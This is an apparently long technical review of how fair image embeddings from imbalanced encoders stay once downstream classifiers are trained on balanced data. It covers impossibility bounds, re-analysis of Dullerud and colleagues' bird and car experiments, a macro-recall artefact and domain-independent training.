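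A bound on accuracy gaps has to compare the groups within each class. The same two-line proof, applied only to diseased eyes, shows that the equal-opportunity gap is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' diseased eyes. Alloula and colleagues prove that if these within-class distances are small and the encoder is frozen, changing the mix of groups in the classifier's training data cannot change either group's accuracy much. But computing these distances requires labels for the task.

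### Guarantees for tasks that nobody has chosen yet

The developers of an encoder rarely know what others will use it to predict. Researchers have therefore looked for fair representations, meaning embeddings that would keep every later classifier fair. Most guarantees concern demographic parity and rest on the total variation bound. This bound is hard to calculate for a neural encoder because nobody can compute the distributions P₁ and P₂ exactly, and a trained adversary may miss group information that a better one would find.

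Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, got around this by restricting the encoder to a small set of possible outputs. They could then count how often each group receives each output and compute an upper bound that holds with high probability. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user set the largest acceptable parity gap and the confidence level. Their method trains an encoder, trains an adversary against it, and checks the adversary's success on held-out data. If the check fails, the method returns no encoder.

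Luo and colleagues tested the method on three tabular datasets, drawing 20 training sets for each setting. It met the chosen limit at least 90% of the time, as guaranteed. Most of the six earlier methods they tried did not do so consistently, even though several had passed on validation data. The guarantee assumes that the adversary is the best possible and that future people resemble those in the data, so it does not cover changes in the mix of groups or in their features.

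Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no embedding can guarantee demographic parity for every population unless it represents everyone identically. If a classifier flags some people and not others, there is a possible population in which it flags everyone in one group and no one in the other, a parity gap of 1. Real populations are less extreme, but a clinic's patients do differ from the people in an encoder's training images.

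Their main theorem concerns equalized odds and doesn't require the population to change. It covers two tasks on the same people whose labels are neither identical nor exactly reversed, where the positive label is more common in one group for at least one task. No embedding can then allow perfect accuracy on both tasks while ensuring that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both. This is because a perfect classifier for one task is also a possible classifier for the other, where its errors will usually be uneven across groups.

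Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, find a conflict within a single task. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of positives in the two groups. If they differ, an embedding whose distribution is the same in both groups, both overall and within each class, carries no information about the label. For approximate fairness they prove that, in each group,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₁ − p₂|,

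where ε is the demographic parity gap and ρ is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. If half of group 1 and a quarter of group 2 have the disease, a classifier that flags 90% of diseased and 10% of healthy eyes in either group must have ε + ρ of at least 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Balanced training data do not lift this limit, because p₁ and p₂ describe the people whom the classifier will assess. Which embedding would serve a whole family of tasks best is, they write, an open problem.

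Shen and colleagues prove that if an embedding reveals little about the group and predicts a task well, then seven measures of unfairness, including the gaps in true and false positive rates, are all small for that task. This is consistent with Lechner and colleagues' result because it assumes a fixed population and leaves out tasks that the embedding predicts poorly.

Most of the impossibility results rule out only a guarantee that covers every classifier, including one that a malicious user builds to discriminate, so they are limited evidence about balanced training. Someone who collects balanced data is trying to be accurate or fair, and may well find a good classifier even on an embedding without such a guarantee. The lower bound on each group's error is a stronger obstacle because it also applies to well-meaning users.

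### Few examples in many dimensions

So far the classifier has had unlimited data. A balanced set is often small, because the scarcest group or class limits its size, and the classifier then has to estimate its weights from few examples. Turgeman and Tirer work out the cost for a simple classifier that averages the training embeddings of each class and assigns a new image to the nearer average. With N examples of each of two classes and d numbers per embedding, the error is approximately

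Q( √S / √(1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4SN²)) ),

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and √S is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint, in standard deviations. As N grows, the error falls to Q(√S). The example of lost information has √S = 2 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2, which gives the floors of 2.3% and 30.9% again. Suppose the classes are that far apart in a longer embedding whose other directions are pure noise, and that each group has its own classifier.

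| Examples per class | Group 1, d = 128 | Group 2, d = 128 | Group 1, d = 4,096 | Group 2, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2% | 42.0% | 27.6% | 48.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 32.8% | 5.2% | 43.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 31.1% | 2.6% | 35.5% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 30.9% | 2.3% | 30.9% |

Although both groups have the same number of examples, group 2 needs many more to overcome estimation error because its classes are closer together. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the gap in error between the groups is 21 percentage points at 50 examples per class, grows to 38 at 1,000, and then shrinks towards 29. A gap measured on a modest balanced set can therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between the groups' error floors.

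The formula also shows why encoders are useful even though they cannot add information. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, with balanced data and any finite N, reducing the number of dimensions lowers this approximate error as long as the distance between the classes is preserved. An encoder that turns hundreds of thousands of pixel values into a few thousand numbers can therefore make the task much easier to learn, even if it slightly raises the lowest achievable error.

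Balancing by weighting examples can also lose its effect in high dimensions. With 4,096 numbers per image, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of up to 4,097 images perfectly, whatever their labels. In experiments on data that a straight line could separate, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reported that logistic regression eventually reached the same widest-margin boundary whatever weights the examples had. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) had found that the effect of weighting also faded in deep networks, but that discarding surplus examples made a lasting difference and penalising large model weights changed the outcome. When the classes overlap, weighting examples does have an effect, though it may do little more than move the threshold. In the simple model that *Imbalanced Adversarial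 Training with Reweighting* (2021) analysed, it changed the constant b but not the direction of w.

Discarding examples to reach equal numbers brings back the problem of small samples. In principle, one can separate estimation error from the floor, the level where each group's error stops falling, by training on increasing amounts of data. Chen and colleagues fit curves of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They caution that δ is often hard to estimate because the first term still dominates at practical sample sizes. Even a good estimate of δ includes any bias from the choice of model, so a high value for one group doesn't prove that the embedding has lost the information needed to classify that group.

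## The test with four kinds of classifier

In 2022, Dullerud and colleagues tested whether training a classifier on balanced data can make up for an encoder trained on unbalanced data. They froze the encoders that had trained on only a tenth of the usual images for 50 bird species or car models, and used them to embed the original training images, which are balanced by class. They then trained four kinds of downstream classifier (logistic regression, a support vector machine, k-means and a random forest) on these embeddings and their labels. They did the same with the encoders from the balanced control.

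This form of balancing is about as favourable as a user could get. CUB200 has roughly 30 training photographs per species, so the encoder was trained on only about three of each rare species. The classifier was trained on all 30, rather than on repeated copies of the same three. If the rare species still do worse than in the control, unequal numbers of photographs in the second stage can't be the reason.

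### How each classifier uses an embedding

All four classifiers receive the same 128 numbers per image but combine them differently, so a distortion that barely affects one may seriously affect another.

Logistic regression for many classes has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and turns the scores into probabilities:

Pr(Y = k | z) = exp(w_k·z + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z + b_j).

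For 200 species, training fits 200 × 129 = 25,800 numbers to about 6,000 photographs, so it needs a limit on the weights to keep them from growing to fit every quirk of the training set. Dullerud and colleagues used scikit-learn, a standard software library that penalises large squared weights by default, as *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* notes. Logistic regression draws a flat boundary between any two classes, so it can cope with a species whose photographs have all shifted together, but not with one whose photographs lie on both sides of another species.

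A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. *CT-Malaria Detection via Adaptive-Weighted Deep Learning Models*, which applies several of these classifiers to features from a neural network, gives the linear version as

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where yᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, ξᵢ is how far image i falls short of the margin, and C sets the cost of falling short. Images well beyond the margin have no influence on the result. The boundary depends only on the remaining ones, the support vectors, so this method should be sensitive to what happens at the edges of a class and indifferent to its core.

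The boundary can be curved. A kernel k(zᵢ, z) measures the similarity of a new image to each support vector, and the predicted class is the sign of Σ αᵢyᵢk(zᵢ, z) + b, where αᵢ is the learned weight of support vector i. With the popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel, similarity decreases with distance, and the boundary can curve around a cluster. To handle many classes, the software combines many two-class machines.

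A random forest combines the predictions of decision trees. Each tree splits the training images into two sets by comparing one number in the embedding with a threshold, then splits each set again, and so on. A common rule is to choose the split that most reduces the impurity Σ p_c(1 − p_c), where p_c is the share of class c in a set. The impurity is zero for a set with only one species and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. Each tree trains on a random sample of the images, and each split is chosen from a random selection of the numbers in the embedding.

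Each split in a forest uses a single number, so forests do poorly when the evidence is spread thinly over many numbers. Suppose the average embeddings of two species differ by 0.05 in each of 100 numbers, and photographs of either species vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each number, independently. One split gets 30.9% of the photographs wrong, while a linear classifier that adds up all 100 numbers gets almost none wrong. If the standard deviation is 0.08 instead, the single split's error rises to 37.7% and the linear classifier's to only 0.09%. A forest makes up some of this difference by combining many splits, but it needs many examples to do so.

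Metric learning may well produce embeddings of this kind. Its losses depend on distances or angles between embeddings, which don't change when all the embeddings are rotated together. So putting the difference between two species into one number doesn't lower the loss.

K-means, unlike the other three, ignores the labels. It places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Because it uses only distance from the centre, it works best when classes are about equally wide. It tends to assign a scattered class's outlying images to neighbouring classes or split the class across several centres.

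The result is a set of numbered clusters, and someone still has to match them to classes. Suppose k-means sorts 30 photographs of each of three sparrows like this:

| Cluster | House sparrow | Song sparrow | Rare sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 11 |

One rule labels each cluster with its most common species. Cluster A becomes "house sparrow" and both B and C become "song sparrow", which is right for 57 of the 90 photographs but never identifies a rare sparrow. Another rule uses each species exactly once and picks the pairing with the most correct labels. Cluster C then becomes "rare sparrow", and 56 photographs are labeled correctly, including 11 of the 30 rare sparrows (37%).

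Dullerud and colleagues write only that k-means "showed poor performance" and report no gaps for it, so the evidence from this experiment comes from the other three classifiers. The poor performance is a little surprising, because k-means clusters of the test images agreed fairly well with the bird species, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.86. That score tends to be high when there are many small clusters, so it may overstate the agreement, but the matching step may also have contributed to the poor performance.

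### The gaps in accuracy

Here are the accuracy gaps between common and rare bird species for the seven unbalanced encoders, sorted by the random forest's gap.

| Loss | Choice of comparisons | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Distance-weighted | 0.121 | 0.181 | 0.106 |
| Triplet | Semi-hard | 0.175 | 0.134 | 0.082 |
| Triplet | Distance-weighted | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.071 |
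| Proxy-NCA | Class stand-ins | 0.214 | 0.169 | 0.063 |
| Margin | Semi-hard | 0.255 | 0.131 | 0.058 |
| Multisimilarity | Built into the loss | 0.282 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| Margin | Distance-weighted | 0.325 | 0.131 | 0.043 |

The gaps in the balanced controls were at or below about 0.02, so nearly all of each larger gap is excess. Even the smallest, 0.043 ± 0.028, is probably not chance. If the second figure is the standard deviation across the ten random draws of rare species, the standard error of the average is about 0.009. The gap then exceeds the control's 0.009 by almost four standard errors. (The 45.9% that the paper gives as its largest downstream gap is for macro-averaged recall, a measure on which the controls have large gaps too.)

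The results for cars were much the same. These are the accuracy gaps on CARS196 for five of the encoders. The gaps in the controls were within about 0.005 of zero.

| Loss | Choice of comparisons | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Distance-weighted | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.086 |
| Triplet | Distance-weighted | 0.168 | 0.131 | 0.063 |
| Proxy-NCA | Class stand-ins | 0.221 | 0.155 | 0.076 |
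| Margin | Semi-hard | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0.055 |
| Multisimilarity | Built into the loss | 0.260 | 0.117 | 0.047 |

As with Recall@1, the overall scores give an estimate of how much the common and the rare species each gained or lost, assuming every species has the same number of test images. The estimates below are for the margin loss with distance-weighted sampling on the birds.

| Classifier | Common species, control | Common species, unbalanced encoder | Rare species, control | Rare species, unbalanced encoder |
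|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With the support vector machine, the rare species lose only one or two percentage points, and more than half of the excess gap comes from the common species doing better. With the random forest, the rare species lose about 26 points. With logistic regression, overall accuracy rose from 0.815 in the control to 0.827, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

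The support vector machine did best with that encoder. By the same calculation, its accuracy on rare species fell from about 0.80 to 0.73 with the contrastive loss. On the cars with the multisimilarity loss, accuracy on rare models fell from about 0.89 to 0.84 with the support vector machine, from 0.89 to 0.79 with logistic regression, and from 0.82 to 0.60 with the random forest.

### How much depends on the classifier

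Dullerud and colleagues write that the spread of bias to the second stage "does not appear to depend on the downstream classifier chosen". For accuracy, this is true of the direction of the effect. The gap was larger with the unbalanced encoder than in the control in all 21 combinations of encoder and classifier on the birds, and in all 15 in the table for the cars. For macro-averaged precision and recall, the direction did depend on the classifier. With the support vector machine, the gap was often smaller with the unbalanced encoder than in the control.

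The size of the accuracy gap depends heavily on the classifier. With the margin loss and distance-weighted sampling, the random forest's gap on the birds is more than seven times the support vector machine's. Averaged over the seven encoders, the gap is 0.22 for the random forest, 0.15 for logistic regression and 0.07 for the support vector machine.

Which encoder is fairest also depends on the classifier. In the table for the birds, the random forest's gap grows from each row to the next while the support vector machine's shrinks, so the seven encoders rank in exactly opposite orders for the two classifiers. Many of the differences between neighbouring rows are smaller than the variation between draws, but the reversal is nearly the same for the cars, with only the triplet and Proxy-NCA encoders out of place. A developer who wanted the smallest gap would choose the contrastive loss with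 a random forest and the margin loss with a support vector machine.

The size of the gap in the embedding doesn't determine the size of the gap in the classifier either. Proxy-NCA had the largest Recall@1 gap on the birds, but its gap ranked third with logistic regression and fourth with each of the other two classifiers. With the margin loss and distance-weighted sampling, the gap was 0.212 in the embedding, 0.325 in the random forest and 0.043 in the support vector machine.

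These differences help show how much information the unbalanced training destroyed. The support vector machine classified about 79% of the rare species' photographs correctly, so the embeddings must have contained enough information for that. The random forest used the same embeddings but classified only 49% correctly. That 30-point gap can't be due to information the encoder discarded. In Chen, Johansson and Sontag's terms, it is bias or variance in the classifier, not noise.

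The same figure shows whether the rare species had scattered or merged, which Recall@1 and NMI did not. If all 50 had collapsed to a single point, no classifier could have identified more than about 2% of their photographs. A few pairs of similar species may have merged, but most of the species clearly remained distinct.

Dullerud and colleagues conclude that the bias "cannot be addressed at the level of downstream classifiers", but the accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion. Balanced data did not close the gap with any of the three classifiers, and the support vector machine still left an excess gap of between 0.03 and 0.09 on the birds. But replacing a random forest with a support vector machine removed most of the gap for some encoders. With the margin loss and distance-weighted sampling, the switch also raised overall accuracy from 0.735 to 0.82.

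### Why the support vector machine may leave a smaller gap

The paper doesn't explain why the classifiers differ, and it doesn't give their settings, so the explanations here are inferences.

One possible reason is that the rare species' photographs, most of which the encoder had never seen, are probably more scattered than those of the common species. The two kinds of classifier respond differently when one group is more scattered than the other.

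Suppose the embedding is a single number, a common species' training photographs lie between −1.1 and −0.9, and a rare species' are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A support vector machine puts the boundary where the margin is widest, halfway between the nearest edges, at −0.45. Logistic regression with a very strong penalty on its weight puts it halfway between the two averages, at 0. As the penalty weakens, the boundary moves towards −0.45. The support vector machine would correctly classify a new photograph of the rare species at −0.2, while heavily penalised logistic regression would assign it to the common species. The support vector machine leaves more room for the scattered class because its boundary doesn't depend on the photographs in the middle of the tight one.

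The support vector machine may also have been more flexible. By default, scikit-learn's standard version uses an RBF kernel and trains a separate machine for each pair of classes. For 200 species that makes 19,900 boundaries, each of which can curve and has to separate only two species. Logistic regression has one weight vector per species, which has to separate that species from the other 199 at once. If the researchers used these defaults, some of the difference between the two classifiers has nothing to do with margins. Training a linear support vector machine on the same embeddings would show how much.

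The random forest probably has large gaps because it splits on one number at a time. Even in the control, it was less accurate on the birds (0.757) than logistic regression (0.815) or the support vector machine (0.81). The uniformity scores offer some support for this explanation. On the cars, a few directions accounted for much of the variation in the contrastive and triplet embeddings, which scored 0.457 and 0.293, and the random forest had its smallest gaps on these two. The other three encoders spread their variation more evenly, with scores between 0.09 and 0.16, and the forest's gaps were larger. With only five encoders, this is suggestive at best. Rotating the embeddings at random would test the explanation directly, because it could change the forest's results a good deal but would not affect a support vector machine with an RBF kernel.

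### Milder imbalance

Dullerud and colleagues also trained encoders on data with milder imbalances than the main experiment's 13 to 1, and always trained the classifier on balanced data. They label the balanced control 50-50, so 40-60 presumably means that a common class had one and a half times as many images as a rare one.

At 40-60 on the cars, the random forest already had larger gaps than in the control. As the imbalance increased, the gaps grew with all three classifiers, on both the cars and the birds. This is good evidence that the imbalance causes the gaps, because chance differences in which classes became rare would not make the gaps grow steadily.

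The result at 40-60 is less informative about other classifiers. The random forest had the largest gap of the three for most encoders, so it is the most likely to show a small distortion. The support vector machine's gap was as low as 0.043 even at a ratio of 13 to 1. At 1.5 to 1, its gap could easily be too small to distinguish from the variation between draws.

### Later comparisons of classifiers

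As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a full replication with a deliberately unbalanced encoder, a balanced control and several kinds of classifier trained on balanced data. More recent work tends to vary the encoder and keep the classifier fixed. For example, *FairSplit* (2026) uses three frozen encoders to test whether a method for making embeddings fairer carries over to a new task, but the classifier is always linear. *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* compares three kinds of classifier on skin lesions, but their inputs are an image model's output probabilities and clinical data instead of embeddings.

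The closest parallel is a study of chest X-rays, *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The researchers froze a 121-layer network that had trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. Of the CheXpert images they used, 78.2% show White patients, 14.7% Asian patients and 7.1% Black patients. They compressed the network's 1,024-number embeddings and used them to train seven kinds of classifier to detect four conditions. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier finds true cases without raising false alarms. With the network's original last layer, the average difference was 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race.

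Replacing that layer with logistic regression reduced the differences by sex and age but had less effect on those by race. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, gave the best combination of performance and fairness. An ordinary random forest performed close to chance, and the researchers excluded it. A balanced random forest, which trains each tree on equal numbers from each class, was among the most consistent classifiers across groups. Since both forests received the same embeddings, the ordinary one probably failed because its training data had few positive cases.

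Mottez and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier affects the pattern of bias, which agrees with the bird and car results. But they did not balance the classifiers' training data by race and had no encoder trained on balanced data for comparison, so we can't tell from their figures how much unfairness came from the embedding. They also chose the classifiers' settings partly to minimise differences between groups. Their measure depends on how common a condition is, because even random guessing scores higher in a group with more true cases. An enlarged heart, for instance, was present in 18.3% of the images of Black patients and 11.5% of those of White patients.

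In *From Embeddings to Accuracy*, Li, Merkow and colleagues (2025) used a set of classifiers closer to the original one. They trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on frozen embeddings from MedImageInsight, an encoder for medical images. The task was to sort 8,842 radiographs into seven categories, such as breathing tubes and rib fractures. The table shows the difference in average AUC between women and men.

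| Classifier | Difference by sex, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.3 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7 |
| Support vector machine | 0.9 |
| Random forest | 1.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.0 |

All of these are small, and with 709 women and 1,059 men in the test set, the differences between most of the classifiers could be noise. Across five age groups, the standard deviation of the AUC was lowest for the support vector machine, at 0.9 points, and highest for logistic regression, at 2.9. For collapsed lungs alone, it reached 19.0 points with logistic regression, but only about 5.5% of the radiographs are in that category. At that rate, the oldest group of 99 patients would include about five cases.

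The support vector machine did better than logistic regression on age, as it had on the birds and cars, but not on sex. This study also had no balanced control, and the categories in its classifiers' training data ranged from 5.5% to 30.3% of the images. Li, Merkow and colleagues found that overall performance varied much more between encoders than between classifiers. The average AUC with a support vector machine was 93.8% on MedImageInsight embeddings, while no classifier reached 78% on embeddings from Med-Flamingo, another medical model.

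In other X-ray experiments, some classifiers detected information about patients that others missed. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) trained three kinds of classifier to predict patients' sex, age and race from the embeddings of several models trained on images paired with text. All three did better than chance on sex and age. For race, a nearest-neighbour classifier was close to chance on almost every model and a linear probe failed on some of them, while a small neural network still did well. So if a linear probe can't detect a group, that is weak evidence that the embedding contains no information about it, and a more flexible downstream classifier could still treat that group differently.

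## How much of the measured gap comes from the embedding

In their introduction, Dullerud and colleagues report subgroup gaps of up to 21% in the embedding and up to 45.9% in the downstream classifiers. The first is a gap in Recall@1 and the second is a gap in macro-averaged recall, so the two figures don't show that training a classifier on an unfair embedding roughly doubles the unfairness. The 45.9% gap comes from logistic regression on bird embeddings from the encoder trained with the triplet loss and distance-weighted sampling. The balanced control for that set-up already has a gap of 35.7%.

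So only about 10 of the 46 points are excess. Even that is a poor estimate of the unfairness, because the measure also shrinks real differences between the groups. The same classifier has an accuracy gap of 0.179 and its embedding has a Recall@1 gap of 0.159, so by these measures the classifier is about as unfair as the embedding.

### A gap of 0.40 with no unfairness

Recall for a class is the share of its images that the classifier labels correctly. A macro average takes the recall of each class separately and then averages over the classes. For group a, the paper prints this formula:

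Recall_a = (1/|Y|) · Σ_y TP_a(y) / (TP_a(y) + FN_a(y)),

where TP_a(y) is the number of the group's images of class y that the classifier labels y, FN_a(y) is the number to which it gives another label, and |Y| is the number of possible labels. (The paper swaps the definitions of false negatives and false positives, so its formulas for precision and recall, taken literally, trade places. The problem described here affects both.)

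For the birds, |Y| is 200 for both groups, but the rare group contains only 50 species and the common group 150. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of the photographs of every species right. The rare group's recall is then 50 × 0.8 / 200 = 0.20, and the common group's is 150 × 0.8 / 200 = 0.60. The gap is 0.40, although the classifier does equally well on every species. A perfect classifier would have an even larger gap, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

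Dividing each group's total by its own number of species corrects this and gives 0.80 for both groups. On these data, macro recall would then be almost the same as accuracy, because the species have similar numbers of test photographs. Across all 200 species, for example, logistic regression on the margin-loss encoder with distance-weighted sampling has an accuracy and a macro recall of 0.827. The accuracy gap is therefore the better measure of how much worse the rare species do.

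### What the software probably computed

The recall gaps in the bird controls are mostly between 0.35 and 0.37, a little below what the printed formula predicts. The likely reason is how scikit-learn, the software library the researchers used, computes recall. By default, its *recall_score* function averages over every label found in either the true labels or the predictions. A label found only in the predictions has no true examples, so its recall counts as zero.

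The average for the rare group would then cover the 50 rare species plus every common species that the classifier wrongly predicted at least once. If the mistakes are spread over 100 common species, the rare group's recall is 50 × 0.8 / 150 = 0.27. There are three times as many photographs of common species, so mistakes on those probably include nearly all 50 rare names, and the common group's recall stays close to 0.60. The gap is then 0.33, close to the gap in the controls.

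A separate experiment in the paper, which groups the birds by plumage colour, supports this reading. Olive birds make up 0.51% of the test photographs, about as many as a single species would. Logistic regression has an accuracy of 0.660 on them but a macro recall of only 0.160. That is close to 0.165, the average over four labels, one right and three wrong. Dividing 0.660 by 200 would give 0.003, and averaging over the one true species would give 0.660. On green birds the classifier made no mistakes and the recall is 1.000, which would be impossible with a divisor of 200.

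Macro averaging can reverse the order of two groups. The classifier is more accurate on buff birds than on white ones (0.824 against 0.737), but its macro recall is lower for buff birds (0.212 against 0.342).

Dullerud and colleagues noticed the large gaps in their controls. They considered whether hidden structure in the images, such as the size of the birds, might be the cause, but judged macro averaging more likely. They still used the uncorrected figure in their introduction.

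### Excess gaps in precision and recall

Subtracting the control removes the baseline but not the other distortion. Let A be the overall accuracy and δ the true difference in accuracy between common and rare species. Three quarters of the species are common, so accuracy is A + δ/4 on those and A − 3δ/4 on the rare ones. The printed formula gives

gap = ¾(A + δ/4) − ¼(A − 3δ/4) = A/2 + 3δ/8.

In the recall gap, A/2 (half the overall accuracy) is the artefact, and only three eighths of the true difference is added to it. With an overall accuracy of 80% and a true difference of 0.20, the recall gap would be 0.475, which is 0.075 above the control. With the software's default, the share of the true difference that is included is less predictable, because the result also depends on how many different wrong labels the classifier uses. For the set-up behind the 45.9% figure, the gap exceeds the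 control by about 0.10 in recall and 0.17 in accuracy.

Precision for a rare species should be the share of photographs labelled as that species that really show it. The paper calculates it using only photographs of rare birds, which leaves out every common bird that the classifier mistook for the rare species. A birdwatcher therefore can't use these scores to judge how far to trust a rare identification.

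With those cautions, here are the excess gaps on the birds for five of the seven encoders.

| Loss | Choice of comparisons | Logistic regression: precision | Logistic regression: recall | Random forest: precision | Random forest: recall | Support vector machine: precision | Support vector machine: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Distance-weighted | 0.084 | 0.108 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
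| Triplet | Semi-hard | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Triplet | Distance-weighted | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.062 | 0.076 | −0.010 | −0.038 |
| Proxy-NCA | Class stand-ins | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.017 | −0.048 |
| Margin | Distance-weighted | 0.053 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.130 | −0.031 | −0.070 |

Dullerud and colleagues write that they did not observe a smaller gap with the unbalanced encoder than in the control, either in the embedding or downstream. That is true of the main table they are describing, which covers logistic regression on four encoders, but not of the support vector machine results in their supplement. With the margin loss and distance-weighted sampling, the recall gap was 0.278 with the unbalanced encoder and 0.348 in the control. On the cars with Proxy-NCA, it was 0.273 with the unbalanced encoder and 0.349 in the control.

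A change in the spread of the support vector machine's mistakes could produce these negative values. They don't mean that it favoured the rare species, since its accuracy gap was still larger than in the control. If the software used its default and common birds were mistaken for all 50 rare species, the margin-loss figures imply that rare birds were mistaken for about 100 common species in the control but only about 65 with the unbalanced encoder. That would happen if the classifier more often mistook one rare species for another.

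### Oversampling and domain-independent training

The supplement also reports two attempts to repair the classifiers without changing the encoder. Both methods come from Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), whose *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* compared ways of dealing with a spurious association. They trained networks on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, making five of the classes 95% colour and 5% greyscale, and the other five the reverse. They then tested the networks on equal numbers of colour and greyscale pictures of every class.

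Oversampling draws scarce combinations, such as greyscale pictures from a mostly colour class, more often during training. It raised average accuracy only from 88.5% to 89.1%. Because the network sees the same few pictures repeatedly, it may memorise them. Without random crops and flips to vary the repeated pictures, accuracy was 79.2%.

Domain-independent training gives each group its own last layer on top of a shared encoder. One layer is trained only on colour pictures and the other only on greyscale ones, so neither can learn to predict a picture's class from whether it is in colour.

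There are two main ways to classify a new picture. If its group is known, the user can apply that group's layer alone. Otherwise, the user adds up the scores that all the layers give each class and picks the class with the highest total. Wang and colleagues got 88.9% accuracy with the known group's layer and 92.0% with the sum. They attribute the difference to a single layer having seen few examples of half the classes and being unable to draw on what the other layer had learned.

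Wang and colleagues trained the encoder together with the last layers, but Dullerud and colleagues applied these methods with the encoder frozen. Every class in the earlier experiment also had pictures in both groups, whereas in the main bird experiment the species determines the group, so one last layer would be trained only on common species and the other only on rare ones.

These are the results on the birds.

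| Loss | Choice of comparisons | Accuracy gap, logistic regression | Accuracy gap, oversampling | Accuracy gap, domain-independent | Overall accuracy, oversampling | Overall accuracy, domain-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Distance-weighted | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.003 | 0.828 | 0.809 |
| Margin | Semi-hard | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.014 | 0.818 | 0.794 |
| Triplet | Distance-weighted | 0.179 | 0.177 | 0.024 | 0.829 | 0.798 |
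| Multisimilarity | Built into the loss | 0.141 | 0.142 | 0.024 | 0.832 | 0.805 |
| Contrastive | Distance-weighted | 0.181 | 0.182 | 0.034 | 0.811 | 0.782 |
| Triplet | Semi-hard | 0.134 | 0.135 | 0.077 | 0.806 | 0.749 |
| Proxy-NCA | Class stand-ins | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.140 | 0.828 | 0.823 |

On the birds, oversampling changed the gap by at most 0.002, as expected, because the classifier's training data already had about equal numbers of each species. On the cars, it reduced the gap slightly, for example from 0.131 to 0.108 with the triplet loss and distance-weighted sampling, perhaps because the car models are less evenly represented than the bird species.

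In five of the seven settings, domain-independent training cut the gap to between 0.003 and 0.034 and lowered overall accuracy by two or three percentage points. On the cars, the gaps for the same five encoders were between 0.001 and 0.022. In the top row of the table, using the previous section's calculation, accuracy rose from about 0.73 to 0.81 on the rare birds and fell from about 0.86 to 0.81 on the common birds. In the balanced control, logistic regression scored about 0.81 and 0.82 respectively, so the classifier with domain-independent training did nearly as well as if the encoder had been trained on balanced data.

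### Did the repair use the answer?

The value of this result depends on how the classifier labelled the test photographs, which the paper doesn't report. If it used the layer for each bird's known group, the comparison would be unfair. Knowing that a bird belongs to one of the 50 rare species rules out 150 wrong answers, and nobody could know that about a new photograph without identifying the bird.

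This probably did not happen. Knowing the group should have improved accuracy on the common birds as well, because choosing among 150 common species is easier than choosing among 200, but their accuracy fell by about five points. A rule that compares scores across the two layers, such as the sum, fits the figures better.

Under such a rule, the gap may have closed because the two layers' scores were on different scales. One layer learned to choose among 50 species and the other among 150, and training never compared their scores. Wang and colleagues warn that the probabilities from separately trained classifiers are "frequently miscalibrated with respect to each other". A classifier with fewer alternatives tends to be more confident, so the rule would assign more doubtful cases to the rare species, much as a lower threshold for them would.

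The overall precision scores offer some support for this. With ordinary logistic regression on the top-row encoder, overall precision (0.831) is almost equal to accuracy (0.827). With domain-independent training, precision is 0.840 and accuracy is 0.809. Macro precision can exceed accuracy when wrong predictions are concentrated in a few labels, as they would be if the classifier predicted rare species too often.

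If so, the repair moved errors from rare birds to common ones. The repair required knowing which species were scarce in the encoder's training data, which the makers of a released encoder may not have published. But the embeddings must have kept the information needed to identify the rare species, because a different way of training the classifier brought both groups to about 81% without changing the encoder.

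The method did badly when the groups were not rare and common classes. For plumage colour it needs twelve layers, and the smallest group has only about 20 training photographs. Overall accuracy dropped from 0.815 to 0.490, and the accuracy gap rose from 0.153 to 0.426. With oversampling, accuracy was 0.802 and the gap was 0.143. The researchers calculated these gaps by ranking the colours by score and subtracting the average of the bottom six from that of the top six, so chance differences alone would produce a positive gap.

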